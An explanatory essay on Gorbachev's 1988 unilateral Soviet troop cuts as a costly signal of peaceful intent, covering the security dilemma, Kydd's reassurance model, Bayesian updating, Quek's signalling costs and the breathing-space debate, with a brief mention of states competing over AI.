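# The Soviet troop cuts of 1988 as a signal of peaceful intent, and what an AI equivalent would need

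## What Gorbachev announced in December 1988

On 7 December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The cuts were unilateral, meaning that the Soviet Union would make them without a treaty and without requiring the United States or its allies to do anything in return. The Soviet side had the larger army, and the two blocs had been arming against each other for four decades. Gorbachev meant the cuts to convince the West that his country had no plans to attack. States that compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may one day need to convince each other of something similar, and historians can read much of the record of the Soviet cuts from both sides.

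### Two alliances and the tanks between them

The United States, Canada and ten European states founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949. In 1955 the Soviet Union set up the Warsaw Pact with the communist states of Eastern Europe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*, by the spring of 1988 NATO had 5.5 million troops, 2.1 million of them American, and the Warsaw Pact had 6.4 million, 5.2 million of them Soviet. The Pact also had over twice as many tanks and over three times as much artillery, which worried NATO more than the gap in troops. Legvold, in *Gorbachev’s New Approach to Conventional Arms Control*, wrote that West Europeans had worried mainly about the armies of the East for nearly forty years.

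The tanks were so alarming because of where they stood. The Soviet Union kept 30 divisions in Eastern Europe, many of them in East Germany, right up against the West German border. For years Soviet planners had prepared for armoured forces to break through NATO's line and drive deep behind it before the defenders could bring up reserves. Divisions that were already forward could start such an attack without a long and visible mobilisation at home, so NATO might have very little warning time, meaning the time between the first detectable preparations and the attack. Two smaller kinds of unit also suggested preparation for an attack. Assault-landing troops seize ground behind an enemy's front, and bridging units use pontoons to carry tanks across rivers, which an army needs mainly if it intends to advance.

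Geography also favored the Soviet Union, which could send troops back to Germany overland, while American reinforcements had to cross an ocean. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the East would have to give up five divisions for every NATO division for the cuts to have equal effect.

Soviet commanders described all this as defence, and some may well have believed it. In May 1988 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, told the alliance's leaders that the danger of war in Europe was growing and that they needed more stockpiles, airstrips and airborne troops. Gorbachev's adviser Georgy Shakhnazarov warned him in *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov’s Report* (1988) that the military's plans could ruin the credibility of Soviet disarmament proposals abroad.

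Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes to defend itself make another less secure, so both arm although neither wants war. A tank division in East Germany could shield the Soviet bloc or lead an invasion of West Germany, and a NATO general could not tell by counting tanks which one Moscow intended. Gorbachev saw this problem and raised it with the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, on 3 November 1988. According to his foreign policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev, in *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary* (1988), Gorbachev pointed to the armour and pontoon units in East Germany and asked how, with all that hanging over them, Westerners could "believe that our doctrine is defensive". The dilemma explains the arms race only if neither side wanted war, and Western governments could not take that for granted.

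### The pledge

The passage on the cuts takes up little more than a page of the official English text of the speech, which the Marxists Internet Archive hosts. Ten months later, American intelligence analysts reviewed each promise in *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a secret memorandum from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the judgments of the American intelligence agencies. By then Moscow had added some tanks from Poland to the promised withdrawals. The deadline for all the cuts was 1 January 1991.

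| Promise | Amount | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in personnel | 500,000, of roughly 5 to 5.5 million | All Soviet forces |
| Cut in personnel | 50,000 | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
| Withdrawal of tanks | 5,000 (later 5,300, with Poland) | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
| Withdrawal and disbanding of tank divisions | 6 | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
| Withdrawal of assault-landing and river-crossing units | No number given | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
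| Cut in tanks | 10,000, including those leaving Eastern Europe | Atlantic to the Urals |
| Cut in artillery | 8,500 pieces | Atlantic to the Urals |
| Cut in combat aircraft | 800 | Atlantic to the Urals |

The Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, in which arms negotiators counted conventional (non-nuclear) forces, is Europe including the western Soviet Union. Some accounts confuse it with Eastern Europe. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, lists all 10,000 tanks, along with the artillery and aircraft, as withdrawals from Eastern Europe in one of its notes. In the speech, Gorbachev gave those figures as totals for the European Soviet Union and the allied countries together. About 5,300 of the tanks were to leave Eastern Europe, and the other 4,700 were to come from forces in the western Soviet Union. He gave no separate Eastern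 European figure for artillery.

The National Intelligence Council counted 44,000 Soviet tanks and 52,500 artillery pieces in the zone at the start of 1989, so the pledge covered a little under a quarter of the tanks and about a sixth of the guns. The cuts were much deeper in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet force would fall from 30 divisions to 24 and lose half its tanks. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, explained in January 1989 that the six divisions Gorbachev had named accounted for only 2,000 of those tanks and that the other 3,300 would come from divisions that were staying. The American analysts concluded that the Pact would need considerably longer to prepare a sustained offensive against NATO. But *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, called the cuts "encouraging but vague" and noted that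 they would leave the Soviet bloc well ahead in tanks, planes and artillery.

The overall cut is harder to assess because Moscow did not publish the size of its forces. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, put them at 5.3 million, while Gorbachev privately told the Politburo six million. On either figure, the cut was somewhat less than a tenth of the total. More than half of it, 260,000 people, was to come from forces east of the Urals, where it would do little for Western Europe's security. American analysts thought that 60,000 of these were probably soldiers returning from Afghanistan.

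The planned cut was larger than the announced one. At a Politburo meeting on 27 and 28 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Politburo Session* (1988), Gorbachev reminded his colleagues that they had added 100,000 construction troops to the cut so that the army could stop drafting students. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wanted to announce a cut of 600,000. Gorbachev refused because he expected endless arguments with the West over whether construction troops counted as troops.

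Gorbachev gave no figures for some of his promises. He spoke of considerable reductions in the Asian part of the country and said that many of the Soviet troops in Mongolia would go home. The divisions left in Eastern Europe were to take on a new structure, translated as "strictly defensive" in the official booklet but "clearly defensive" in the text that the Soviet Mission handed out and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* reprinted. He did not explain how anyone could recognise such a structure. Within three weeks Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Defence Ministry's draft plan had weakened the phrase to "more defensive". Gorbachev also did not say what would happen to the withdrawn tanks, and Soviet spokesmen contradicted one another about this for months.

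### How a mutual plan became a unilateral one

Gorbachev had proposed a cut of 500,000 troops before he decided to act alone. At his summit with President Ronald Reagan in Moscow at the end of May 1988, he suggested that NATO and the Warsaw Pact each cut that many from their forces in Europe. American officials replied that they had seen nearly all of this before and had largely rejected it. East and West had negotiated over forces in Central Europe for 14 years with little result. One NATO proposal, which produced no agreement, would have limited each side to 900,000 soldiers and airmen. By NATO's count, that meant a cut of 280,000 for the Pact and 92,000 for NATO. In Vienna, 35 nations were still arguing over the mandate for new talks.

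Two other Soviet moves had gone better. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries were destroying their land-based intermediate- and shorter-range missiles. Soviet troops, who had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, were withdrawing under the Geneva accords of April 1988 and were due to be out by 15 February 1989.

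In June, Georgy Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, sent Gorbachev a memorandum on the summit (the National Security Archive's *About the Results of the Moscow Summit*). He still listed the half million as one part of a package for negotiation, along with an exchange of data, on-site inspections and the removal of imbalances between the two sides. He reported that Western experts expected an agreement in three or four years at the earliest. More boldly, he suggested that the moment had come for unilateral steps, beginning with things that the Soviet Union would have to give up anyway if the West accepted its plan, such as old tanks, surplus river-crossing equipment and perhaps some artillery. Arbatov thought that this "material evidence" would make Soviet intentions clear to Western publics. He wanted to keep the steps separate from the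 summit so that people would not take them for propaganda.

Others were moving in the same direction. At the Politburo meeting of 20 June, covered in *Notes of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1988), even Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister for most of the Cold War and no reformer, supported unilateral arms reductions. But through the summer, the plan to cut half a million troops still called for cuts by both sides. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev changed his mind because of American inaction. He had hoped to sign a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with Reagan before the presidential election in November, but over the summer he and his colleagues gradually realized they would have to wait for the next president. In September Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, advised him to meet the winner as early as possible and suggested New York,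 where Gorbachev could also speak at the United Nations.

On 31 October Gorbachev went through the speech with Dobrynin, Shevardnadze, Chernyaev and two other advisers. By then he wanted to announce unilateral Soviet reductions. Chernyaev's notes, the National Security Archive's *Conference with advisers* (1988), record Gorbachev calling for "Fulton in reverse". He was referring to Winston Churchill's 1946 speech in Fulton, Missouri, which warned of an "iron curtain" across Europe and which many people remember as the opening of the Cold War. Gorbachev told the group that Westerners would believe the Soviet leadership only when they saw "clearly evident, real steps". He thought it best to get rid of the weapons within two years and then publish how many the country had owned and how many it had left. When Shevardnadze asked whether it was time to take the troops out of Hungary, Gorbachev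 preferred to reduce their numbers first.

Three days later, after the planned agenda was finished, he took the idea to the full Politburo. Chernyaev thought he was clearly nervous. Gorbachev argued that the doctrine Moscow had announced did not match what it was building, and that the economy could not recover while supporting an army of this size. He gave no figure for the cuts, and mentioned only towards the end that he meant unilateral reductions, separate from anything being negotiated in Vienna. Everybody nodded, and Chernyaev guessed that he had witnessed the most important event since April 1985, when Gorbachev launched his reforms.

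It is less certain when the rest of the leadership learned the number. The National Security Archive holds that the Politburo never discussed the full figures. Gorbachev claimed in late December that it had considered the half-million cut. His defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, also insisted that the proposals had gone through both the Politburo and the Defence Council, a smaller body that made its decision on 9 November. If they were right, the Politburo probably heard the figure in the five weeks before the speech.

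The officers were harder to persuade. On 10 November Chernyaev sent Gorbachev a memorandum, which the National Security Archive has translated, on how to win their support. He proposed telling the outside world that the decision came from a report by the Defence Ministry and the General Staff, to prevent speculation about a quarrel between the army and the party. He also wanted to avoid repeating the mass dismissals of officers under Nikita Khrushchev around 1960. He wrote that officers who had to leave should get early promotions to raise their pensions, and that at least a quarter of the savings should go to housing, health care and other social needs in the forces.

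### What Gorbachev wanted from Bush

Gorbachev attached no conditions to the cuts, but he hoped for something in return, above all quick progress with the next US administration. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president, had won the election on 8 November and would take office in January. Near the end of his speech, Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised the new administration a partner who would continue the dialogue "without long pauses and backward movements". He then set out the agenda: a treaty to halve strategic nuclear weapons, a ban on chemical weapons, for which he thought 1989 could be decisive, and talks on conventional forces in Europe. He feared that a new president would spend months reviewing policy and that the momentum of the past three years would be lost.

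Gorbachev met Reagan and Bush that same day on Governors Island, in New York harbour. Bush told him that he wanted to build on what Reagan had achieved but "would need a little time to review the issues". Western leaders remained cautious for many months. Back in Moscow, Gorbachev described Bush to the Politburo as a very cautious politician who would act only under the threat of lost prestige, and he thought the Soviet initiatives had now created that threat. The cuts were therefore also a way to press Washington, and Gorbachev told his colleagues that they could not let the new administration take "a prolonged time out".

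## How an act can show peaceful intentions when words cannot

Soviet leaders had professed peaceful intentions long before 1988, and Western governments had no good reason to take them at their word. A leader who wanted peace would promise it, but so would one who was planning an invasion, since a promise is easy to make and might persuade the victim to lower its guard. Anyone who hears such a promise therefore learns almost nothing about which kind of leader is making it. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of how American officials read Soviet signals during the Cold War, traces the problem to states' incentives to lie and manipulate information.

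An act can be more informative than a promise if a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take it than a state without them. Scholars call such an act a costly signal. It is evidence of peaceful intent because of this difference in willingness, and the size of the sacrifice matters only insofar as it affects that difference. A government that publicly burned a billion dollars would prove only that it was rich if a hostile government could afford to do the same just as easily. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give better examples: cutting military investment, passing up an easy chance to expand, or buying weapons that are useful mainly for defence. Each of these limits a state's ability to attack, so an expansionist state gives up much more than a state with no wish to expand.

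CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has applied the idea to AI, defines costly signals more narrowly, as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. Read literally, that excludes melting down a tank, because the sender has already lost the tank, although CSET's own list of costs allows for such acts.

Costly signals overlap with several other ways states influence each other. A concession gives a rival something it wants. Hostile states also make concessions when they are losing or get something equally valuable in return, so a concession shows peaceful intentions only if a hostile state would have been more reluctant to make it. A confidence-building measure, such as announcing military exercises in advance or inviting foreign observers to them, makes accidents and surprise attacks less likely. But a state that planned to attack in five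 years could accept most such measures today without giving up much.

A sender can also use a costly signal as a show of resolve, to convince a rival that it will fight. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) cites President John F. Kennedy's decision to evacuate the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. With the families gone, the United States had less to lose in a war, which made Kennedy's threat more believable. Reassurance means convincing a rival that the sender does not intend to attack or exploit it, and this calls for acts that make it harder for the sender to attack.

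### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when reassurance can succeed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), an article that also discusses Gorbachev's strategy, and again in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His model has two states. Each is either trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, or untrustworthy, meaning that it prefers to exploit. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes illustrate these preferences with simple numbers:

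| What happens | Value to a trustworthy state | Value to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount if the other side takes advantage of them. They differ only in what they gain when the other side cooperates.

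Suppose first that the states meet only once. Kydd defines trust as the probability, t, that the other state is trustworthy. A trustworthy state that cooperates gets 2 if the other state is trustworthy and also cooperates, and −1 if the other state is untrustworthy, so its expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t). If it refuses to cooperate, its expected payoff is t. Cooperation is the better choice only if t is above one half. In this simplest form of the security dilemma, two trustworthy states with a trust of 0.3 would refuse to cooperate and keep arming against each other, although both would prefer not to.

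Kydd then adds an opening round. The states face the same choice, but all the values are multiplied by a weight, α, which represents how much is at stake compared with the main round. They choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their beliefs and then play the main round. The opening gesture works perfectly if trustworthy states cooperate and untrustworthy ones refuse. Each side then knows whether the other is trustworthy, and two trustworthy states can cooperate safely.

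An untrustworthy state has a reason to fake the gesture. By cooperating at the start, it may win a trustworthy partner's confidence and then exploit that partner in the main round, when more is at stake. But it gives up the chance to exploit the partner immediately, and it risks being exploited itself if the other state is also untrustworthy. With the values in the table, faking stops being worthwhile once α reaches 2t. If trust is below one half, a trustworthy state will risk the gesture only if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

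At a trust of 0.3, the opening stakes therefore have to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the main round. Below 0.6, untrustworthy states will sometimes make the gesture too, so it is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Above 1.5, even trustworthy states hold back, because they would lose too much if they had misjudged the other side. A troop cut can also be too small or too large. Retiring a few hundred obsolete tanks would not have hampered a Soviet government that planned to attack, and pulling every soldier out of Eastern Europe overnight would have been reckless for a government that still feared NATO.

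Some scholars doubt that a gesture of workable size exists in practice. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, call this a Goldilocks problem. They argue that when a state feels insecure, every meaningful gesture is too dangerous, and when it feels secure, a hostile state could safely make the same gesture. Kydd uses the table to argue that a gesture exposes trustworthy and untrustworthy states to the same loss, but only the untrustworthy state also gives up the gains of exploitation. There must then be some level of risk that only a trustworthy state will accept, however low trust is at the start. His logic is right, but the range of suitable risks can be very small. At a trust of 0.1, the opening stakes would have to fall between 0.2 and 0.25, and a government can hardly judge the size of a gesture that precisely.

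The argument depends on trustworthy states being more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, a condition central to Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. His assumptions about the payoffs guarantee this, but it could fail in the real world. A hostile state might be so strong that a large troop cut would hardly weaken it, or so short of money that it had to cut anyway. It might then make the cut as readily as a peaceful state would, and its rivals would learn nothing from it.

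The model also simplifies what a government does when it acts alone. Kydd's two states move at the same time, and neither loses anything if both cooperate in the opening round, so the "cost" of the signal is a risk of loss. Gorbachev moved first and publicly, without knowing how the West would respond, and his cuts involved losses he could not avoid even if NATO responded well.

### How far one act can move a belief

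Real gestures rarely separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones completely, so observers have to decide how much weight to give them. The likelihood ratio measures that weight. It is the probability of the act if the state is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the state is not. A promise of peace has a ratio of about one, because both types of state are about equally likely to make it.

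Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that in late 1988 a Western analyst thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Moscow is trustworthy. She also thinks that a trustworthy Soviet Union would announce a cut like Gorbachev's with probability 0.8, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2, which gives a likelihood ratio of four. Out of 100 possible Soviet Unions, 30 would be trustworthy and 70 would not, and the cut would be announced by 24 of the trustworthy ones and 14 of the others. After hearing the speech, the analyst can rule out every case in which no cut is announced. Of the 38 that remain, 24 are trustworthy, so her belief should rise from 0.3 to 0.63, which is above the one-half that a trustworthy state needed in Kydd's one-round game.

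Announcing a cut is easier than making it. Suppose a trustworthy state that has announced a cut completes it with probability 0.9, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3. Seeing the completed cut should then raise the analyst's belief that Moscow is trustworthy again, to 0.84. If Moscow abandons the plan, her belief should fall to about 0.2, lower than it was before the speech. A public pledge therefore gives observers something to check later, and to hold against the sender if it is broken.

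The most questionable number in the analyst's calculation is 0.2, her estimate of the probability that a hostile state would have made the same announcement. According to the breathing-space hypothesis, Moscow cut forces only to repair its economy and would return to confrontation afterwards, so even an untrustworthy Soviet Union had a strong reason to cut. If she therefore raises her estimate to 0.6, the speech moves her belief only from 0.3 to 0.36, even if she accepts every fact about the tanks.

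### Four ways in which a signal can cost

For years scholars worked with two kinds of cost, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997. A state could tie its hands, so that it would incur a cost later if it broke its word, or it could sink costs it would never recover. Quek noticed that these differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of cost, and he named the two missing ones installment costs and reducible costs. He defined all four with threats in mind, but they carry over to reassurance. The examples here are hypothetical.

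| Kind of cost | When and whether the sender pays | Example in a troop cut |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A leader announces a number and a deadline, and will lose face if the troops stay |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | The army melts down its tanks |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does in the meantime | The state takes on years of pensions for discharged officers |
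| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some or all of them by keeping its word | The state converts a tank factory, which pays off only if it goes on making tractors |

Most real signals combine several of these kinds. Bowen treats conventional troop reductions as a way of sinking costs, but announcing a cut at the United Nations also ties the leader's hands. Each kind has a weakness. A leader who cares little about his reputation loses little by breaking a public promise. A state can also stop incurring installment costs, so observers have reason to discount them unless something holds the state to its commitment.

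Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal's cost to the threatening country was 0, 2 (low) or 10 (high) on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost. The low cost clearly did not raise the rating, and the drop was too small to be statistically reliable. Tying hands produced the same pattern. With installment costs, even the high cost did not raise the rating significantly, which suggests that people gave less weight to costs still to come. Only reducible costs raised the rating at the low level, from 3.11 to 4.04, and they raised it to 4.95 at the high level.

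These were threats, so the figures do not measure how people would react to a troop cut. Still, most low-cost signals failed, which suggests that a token gesture may do little good. Quek's results fit Fearon's earlier suspicion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. A token withdrawal might similarly cast doubt on a government's claim to be peaceful, if observers ask why it did not do more.

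### Osgood's series of small steps

In the early 1960s Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed starting with small steps rather than one big gesture. He called the strategy graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension and takes a small conciliatory step, while keeping its ability to retaliate. It invites the other side to reply, and if the reply is friendly, it takes another step. Burgess and Burgess, who write about conflict resolution, point out that such gestures can also be private. White South African leaders met members of the banned African National Congress abroad before the government released Nelson Mandela in 1990, and these meetings helped make his release possible.

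GRIT and Kydd's model both recommend a limited first move, but they differ over what it has to achieve. Osgood wanted it to be safe for the sender and to start an exchange. In Kydd's model, it has to be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state from making it. A safe GRIT step is easy to take, but also easy for a hostile government to copy, particularly if it expects a reward. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* analyses this problem with a formal model, in which a state that reciprocates both cooperation and refusal gives even a hostile rival a strong incentive to behave well. The state gets more cooperation in the short run but learns less about the rival's intentions.

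Small steps can add up, but slowly. If a trustworthy state is only 10 percent more likely than an untrustworthy one to take each step, it would take about 15 steps to match a single act with a likelihood ratio of four, and only if observers learn something new from each one. If a hostile state willing to take the first step would take all 15, the last 14 add no evidence. The case for GRIT is stronger when a rival is so distrustful, or the sender so exposed, that no large gesture is safe. GRIT can also produce some cooperation with a state that remains hostile, which may be worth having for its own sake.

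Gorbachev's cuts, which were large and came without conditions, lay closer to Kydd's approach than to Osgood's.

### What observers make of a costly signal

Experiments give reasons to doubt that observers draw sensible conclusions from what they see, as the argument so far has assumed. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play a version of Kydd's game for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. The experimenters paired players at random and gave each one the incentives of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy type. They told players the chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, which was one in three, one in two or two in three, and varied the opening stakes from a fifth of the main stakes to twice as much. After the opening round, players guessed their partner's type and stated how confident they were.

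As Kydd predicted, cooperation was stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the opening stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative moves came from trustworthy players, so cooperation was weak evidence that a partner was trustworthy. At the highest stakes, nearly 85 percent did, but many trustworthy players no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players did best at intermediate stakes.

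But they cooperated much less than Kydd's model predicts. Across all levels of trust, such pairs cooperated in the main round just over 40 percent of the time at the most favourable stakes. The figure peaked at 54 percent when trust was highest, in conditions where the model predicts that they would always cooperate. When trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that trustworthy states could reassure each other however little they trusted each other at first, but on this evidence low initial trust makes reassurance much harder.

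Some players expected the worst. Among trustworthy players who would have earned more on average by cooperating in the first round, those who refused raised their trust by 0.19 after seeing a partner cooperate, while those who cooperated raised theirs by 0.25. The pessimists also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 percent of the time compared with 79 percent for the others. The participants were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes allow that experienced officials might behave more rationally. But the students knew the exact odds and weren't facing national enemies, which probably made the game easier than diplomacy.

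Political beliefs can also distort how people read a signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least. People who were already suspicious tended to dismiss the evidence, so the signals pushed opinion further apart. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people accept information that suits their beliefs and look for faults in information that does not.

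People may also weigh friendly and hostile acts differently. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, asked a representative sample of Americans to assess the actions of another country. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not regard the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Americans in 1988 had the same bias, they would probably not have seen a cut of somewhat less than a tenth of the Soviet armed forces as conciliatory. Governments, however, have intelligence agencies and years to watch what happens, while the survey respondents read one short description.

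Bowen raises a different objection, based on what officials did during the Cold War. He argues that what the Soviet Union gave up to send a signal cannot by itself explain why American policymakers believed some signals and not others. He says the policymakers looked instead for signs that Soviet leaders were risking their own political positions.

Whether further cuts would persuade a sceptic depends on why he is unconvinced. Suppose one sceptic starts with a belief of only 0.05 that Moscow is trustworthy but accepts the analyst's likelihood ratios. The completed cut raises his belief to 0.39, and another round of equally strong evidence would raise it to 0.88, so he eventually agrees with the analyst. A second sceptic also starts at 0.05 but believes that a hostile Soviet Union would have been just as likely to make and complete the same cuts. His likelihood ratio is one, so he stays at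 0.05 however many tanks are withdrawn. To change his mind, he would need a reason to think that a hostile Soviet Union would have kept its tanks where they were.

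## What the cuts cost, and whether a hostile Soviet Union would have made them

The breathing-space hypothesis gave Western sceptics an explanation for the cuts that required no change of heart in Moscow. The argument goes like this:

1. The Soviet economy was failing, and military spending was a large part of the reason.
2. The army could not find enough good conscripts.
3. Cutting troops and tanks saved money.
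4. The forces that remained were still very large.
5. A Soviet Union that was hostile but exhausted would therefore have made the same cuts.

Some people who spoke of a breathing space did not predict a return to confrontation afterwards. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, for example, argued that Gorbachev needed a pause in the arms race to rebuild the economy and reform the political system. The Heritage Foundation thought that he might want a genuine accommodation with the West, or might still be seeking domination by dividing NATO, and it advised Washington to prepare for both.

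### How far the economy explains the cuts

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) makes a strong case that the economy forced Moscow to retreat. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell by half between 1975 and 1980. When Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy had outgrown the Soviet one by an estimated average of one percentage point a year for a decade, and the true gap was probably wider. Defence took about 40 percent of the state budget and 15 to 20 percent of national output, at least four times the American share. Moscow also sent its allies energy and raw materials in exchange for goods that were mostly worse than it could have bought on the world market. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers and the United States nearly 8.7 million, while Soviet officers expected the next generation of weapons to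 depend on microelectronics.

Much of this was already clear in 1985, but instead of cutting the army then, Gorbachev raised military spending, apparently expecting faster growth to pay for it. The growth never came, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of national output in 1986 to 8.8 percent in 1988. A sceptic could fairly say that Gorbachev turned to large cuts only after his plan to fund the military through growth had failed.

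Even Soviet hard-liners accepted that the country had to retrench. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, who joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that "we simply lacked the power to oppose" NATO's members. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff until the time of the speech, wrote that the Soviet Union had exhausted its economic means for military confrontation. Both men were looking back, but Brooks and Wohlforth point out that conservatives who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had good reason to deny that the country had to retrench.

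This evidence supports the sceptics up to a point. If men like Yazov saw no way to continue the arms race, a hostile Soviet government would probably have cut something, but it might not have cut the same things. Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain the general decision to retrench, and say their argument does not account for every individual decision.

American intelligence agencies also thought that the economy was the main motive. They gave this view in the CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), National Intelligence Estimate 11-14-89, a formal joint judgment in which any agency may record dissent. The agencies estimated that Soviet defence spending had grown by about 3 percent a year in real terms since 1985, and thought that Gorbachev had acted in 1988 partly because planners were preparing the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995. They argued that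 withdrawing the six tank divisions would have been enough if he had wanted only a political effect.

Most of the agencies expected defence to take a declining share of national output until the end of the century, and thought it highly unlikely that the ground forces would start growing again before then. They did not conclude that Moscow would rearm once the economy recovered. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, disagreed. The new Soviet doctrine of "reasonable sufficiency" held that an army should be strong enough to repel an attack but too weak to launch one. He thought its main purposes were to prepare the ground for arms proposals, raise Western hopes of large reductions and weaken support for modernising NATO's forces. If Gorbachev had not achieved his minimum goals by the mid-1990s, the director expected Moscow to return to its old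 way of building weapons, whatever the expense.

Both sides accepted that the Soviet economy was in trouble. They disagreed about what Moscow would do later, and nobody could settle that from the state of the economy in 1988.

### Conscripts, savings and the army that remained

The Heritage Foundation also pointed to a shrinking pool of recruits, but this was slightly out of date by the time of the speech. The number of draft-age men had been falling since 1980, but according to the Estimate it reached its lowest point in 1987 and was then roughly stable. To fill the ranks during the shortage, the army had lowered its physical and mental standards, and some recruits spoke Russian poorly. A smaller army could be more selective, so a government of either type had a reason to cut soldiers. But a shortage of good soldiers is a poor reason to withdraw tank divisions from the front, because an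 army short of men can thin out its rear units and keep the forward ones full.

The evidence on savings is less clear. In January 1989 Gorbachev announced that defence spending would fall by 14.2 percent and arms production by 19.5 percent over two years. The American agencies thought cuts on this scale could give the civilian economy a meaningful boost in the longer term. But they had not yet seen Moscow scale back or delay any major weapons programme for economic reasons, and they expected trouble measuring exact spending. Brooks and Wohlforth report that in December 1988 Gorbachev refused to publish the true cost of defence because he feared that people at home and abroad would find the troop cuts absurdly small by comparison.

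The agencies also thought that, over the long term, the chance to slow NATO's modernisation probably mattered more to Moscow than the direct savings. If Western voters stopped supporting new weapons, the Soviet Union would not have to match them. Sceptics could add this benefit to their case, because it would appeal to a government that hoped to catch up as well as to a peaceful one.

The sceptics were right about the size of the forces that would remain. The agencies expected the Warsaw Pact to remain the largest concentration of military power in the world throughout the 1990s, and the Soviet Union to keep producing more weapons than any other country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*, the Soviet advantage in tanks would fall only from 2.5:1 to 2:1. In the same newspaper's *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988),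 a Pentagon analyst compared the loss of six divisions to "a wart on a pickle". Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's recently retired head of policy, warned that the West would gain almost nothing if Moscow discarded only its worst-trained troops and oldest tanks.

Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought the Soviet promise to make the forces in Eastern Europe clearly defensive was far more important than the numbers. A country can keep a huge army and still give up the parts that make an attack easy.

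Soviet forces in Eastern Europe accounted for only a tenth of the troops cut but more than half of the tanks. A government that wanted only to save money could have cut nearly as many troops without touching its forward divisions.

### What Moscow gave up

The cuts harmed the Soviet Union in several ways. Some of the losses would have been much worse for a government that planned to attack than for one that did not. The losses fit only roughly into Quek's four kinds of cost, which differ in when a state bears them and whether it can avoid them.

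| What Moscow gave up | Closest kind of cost | Who would miss it more |
|---|---|---|
| Half its tanks in Eastern Europe | Sunk, if the army destroyed them | A hostile government |
| Much of its ability to attack at short notice | Installment, for as long as the units stayed away | A hostile government, by a wide margin |
| Some of its means of holding Eastern Europe | Installment, since the risk of losing control continued | Both, though a hostile government somewhat more |
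| Goodwill among its officers | Partly sunk, partly reducible | Uncertain |

The tanks were a sunk cost only if the army melted them down. If it stored them, Moscow could have returned them to service by breaking its word. Storage would therefore have made the signal much weaker, even though the same number of tanks would have left East Germany.

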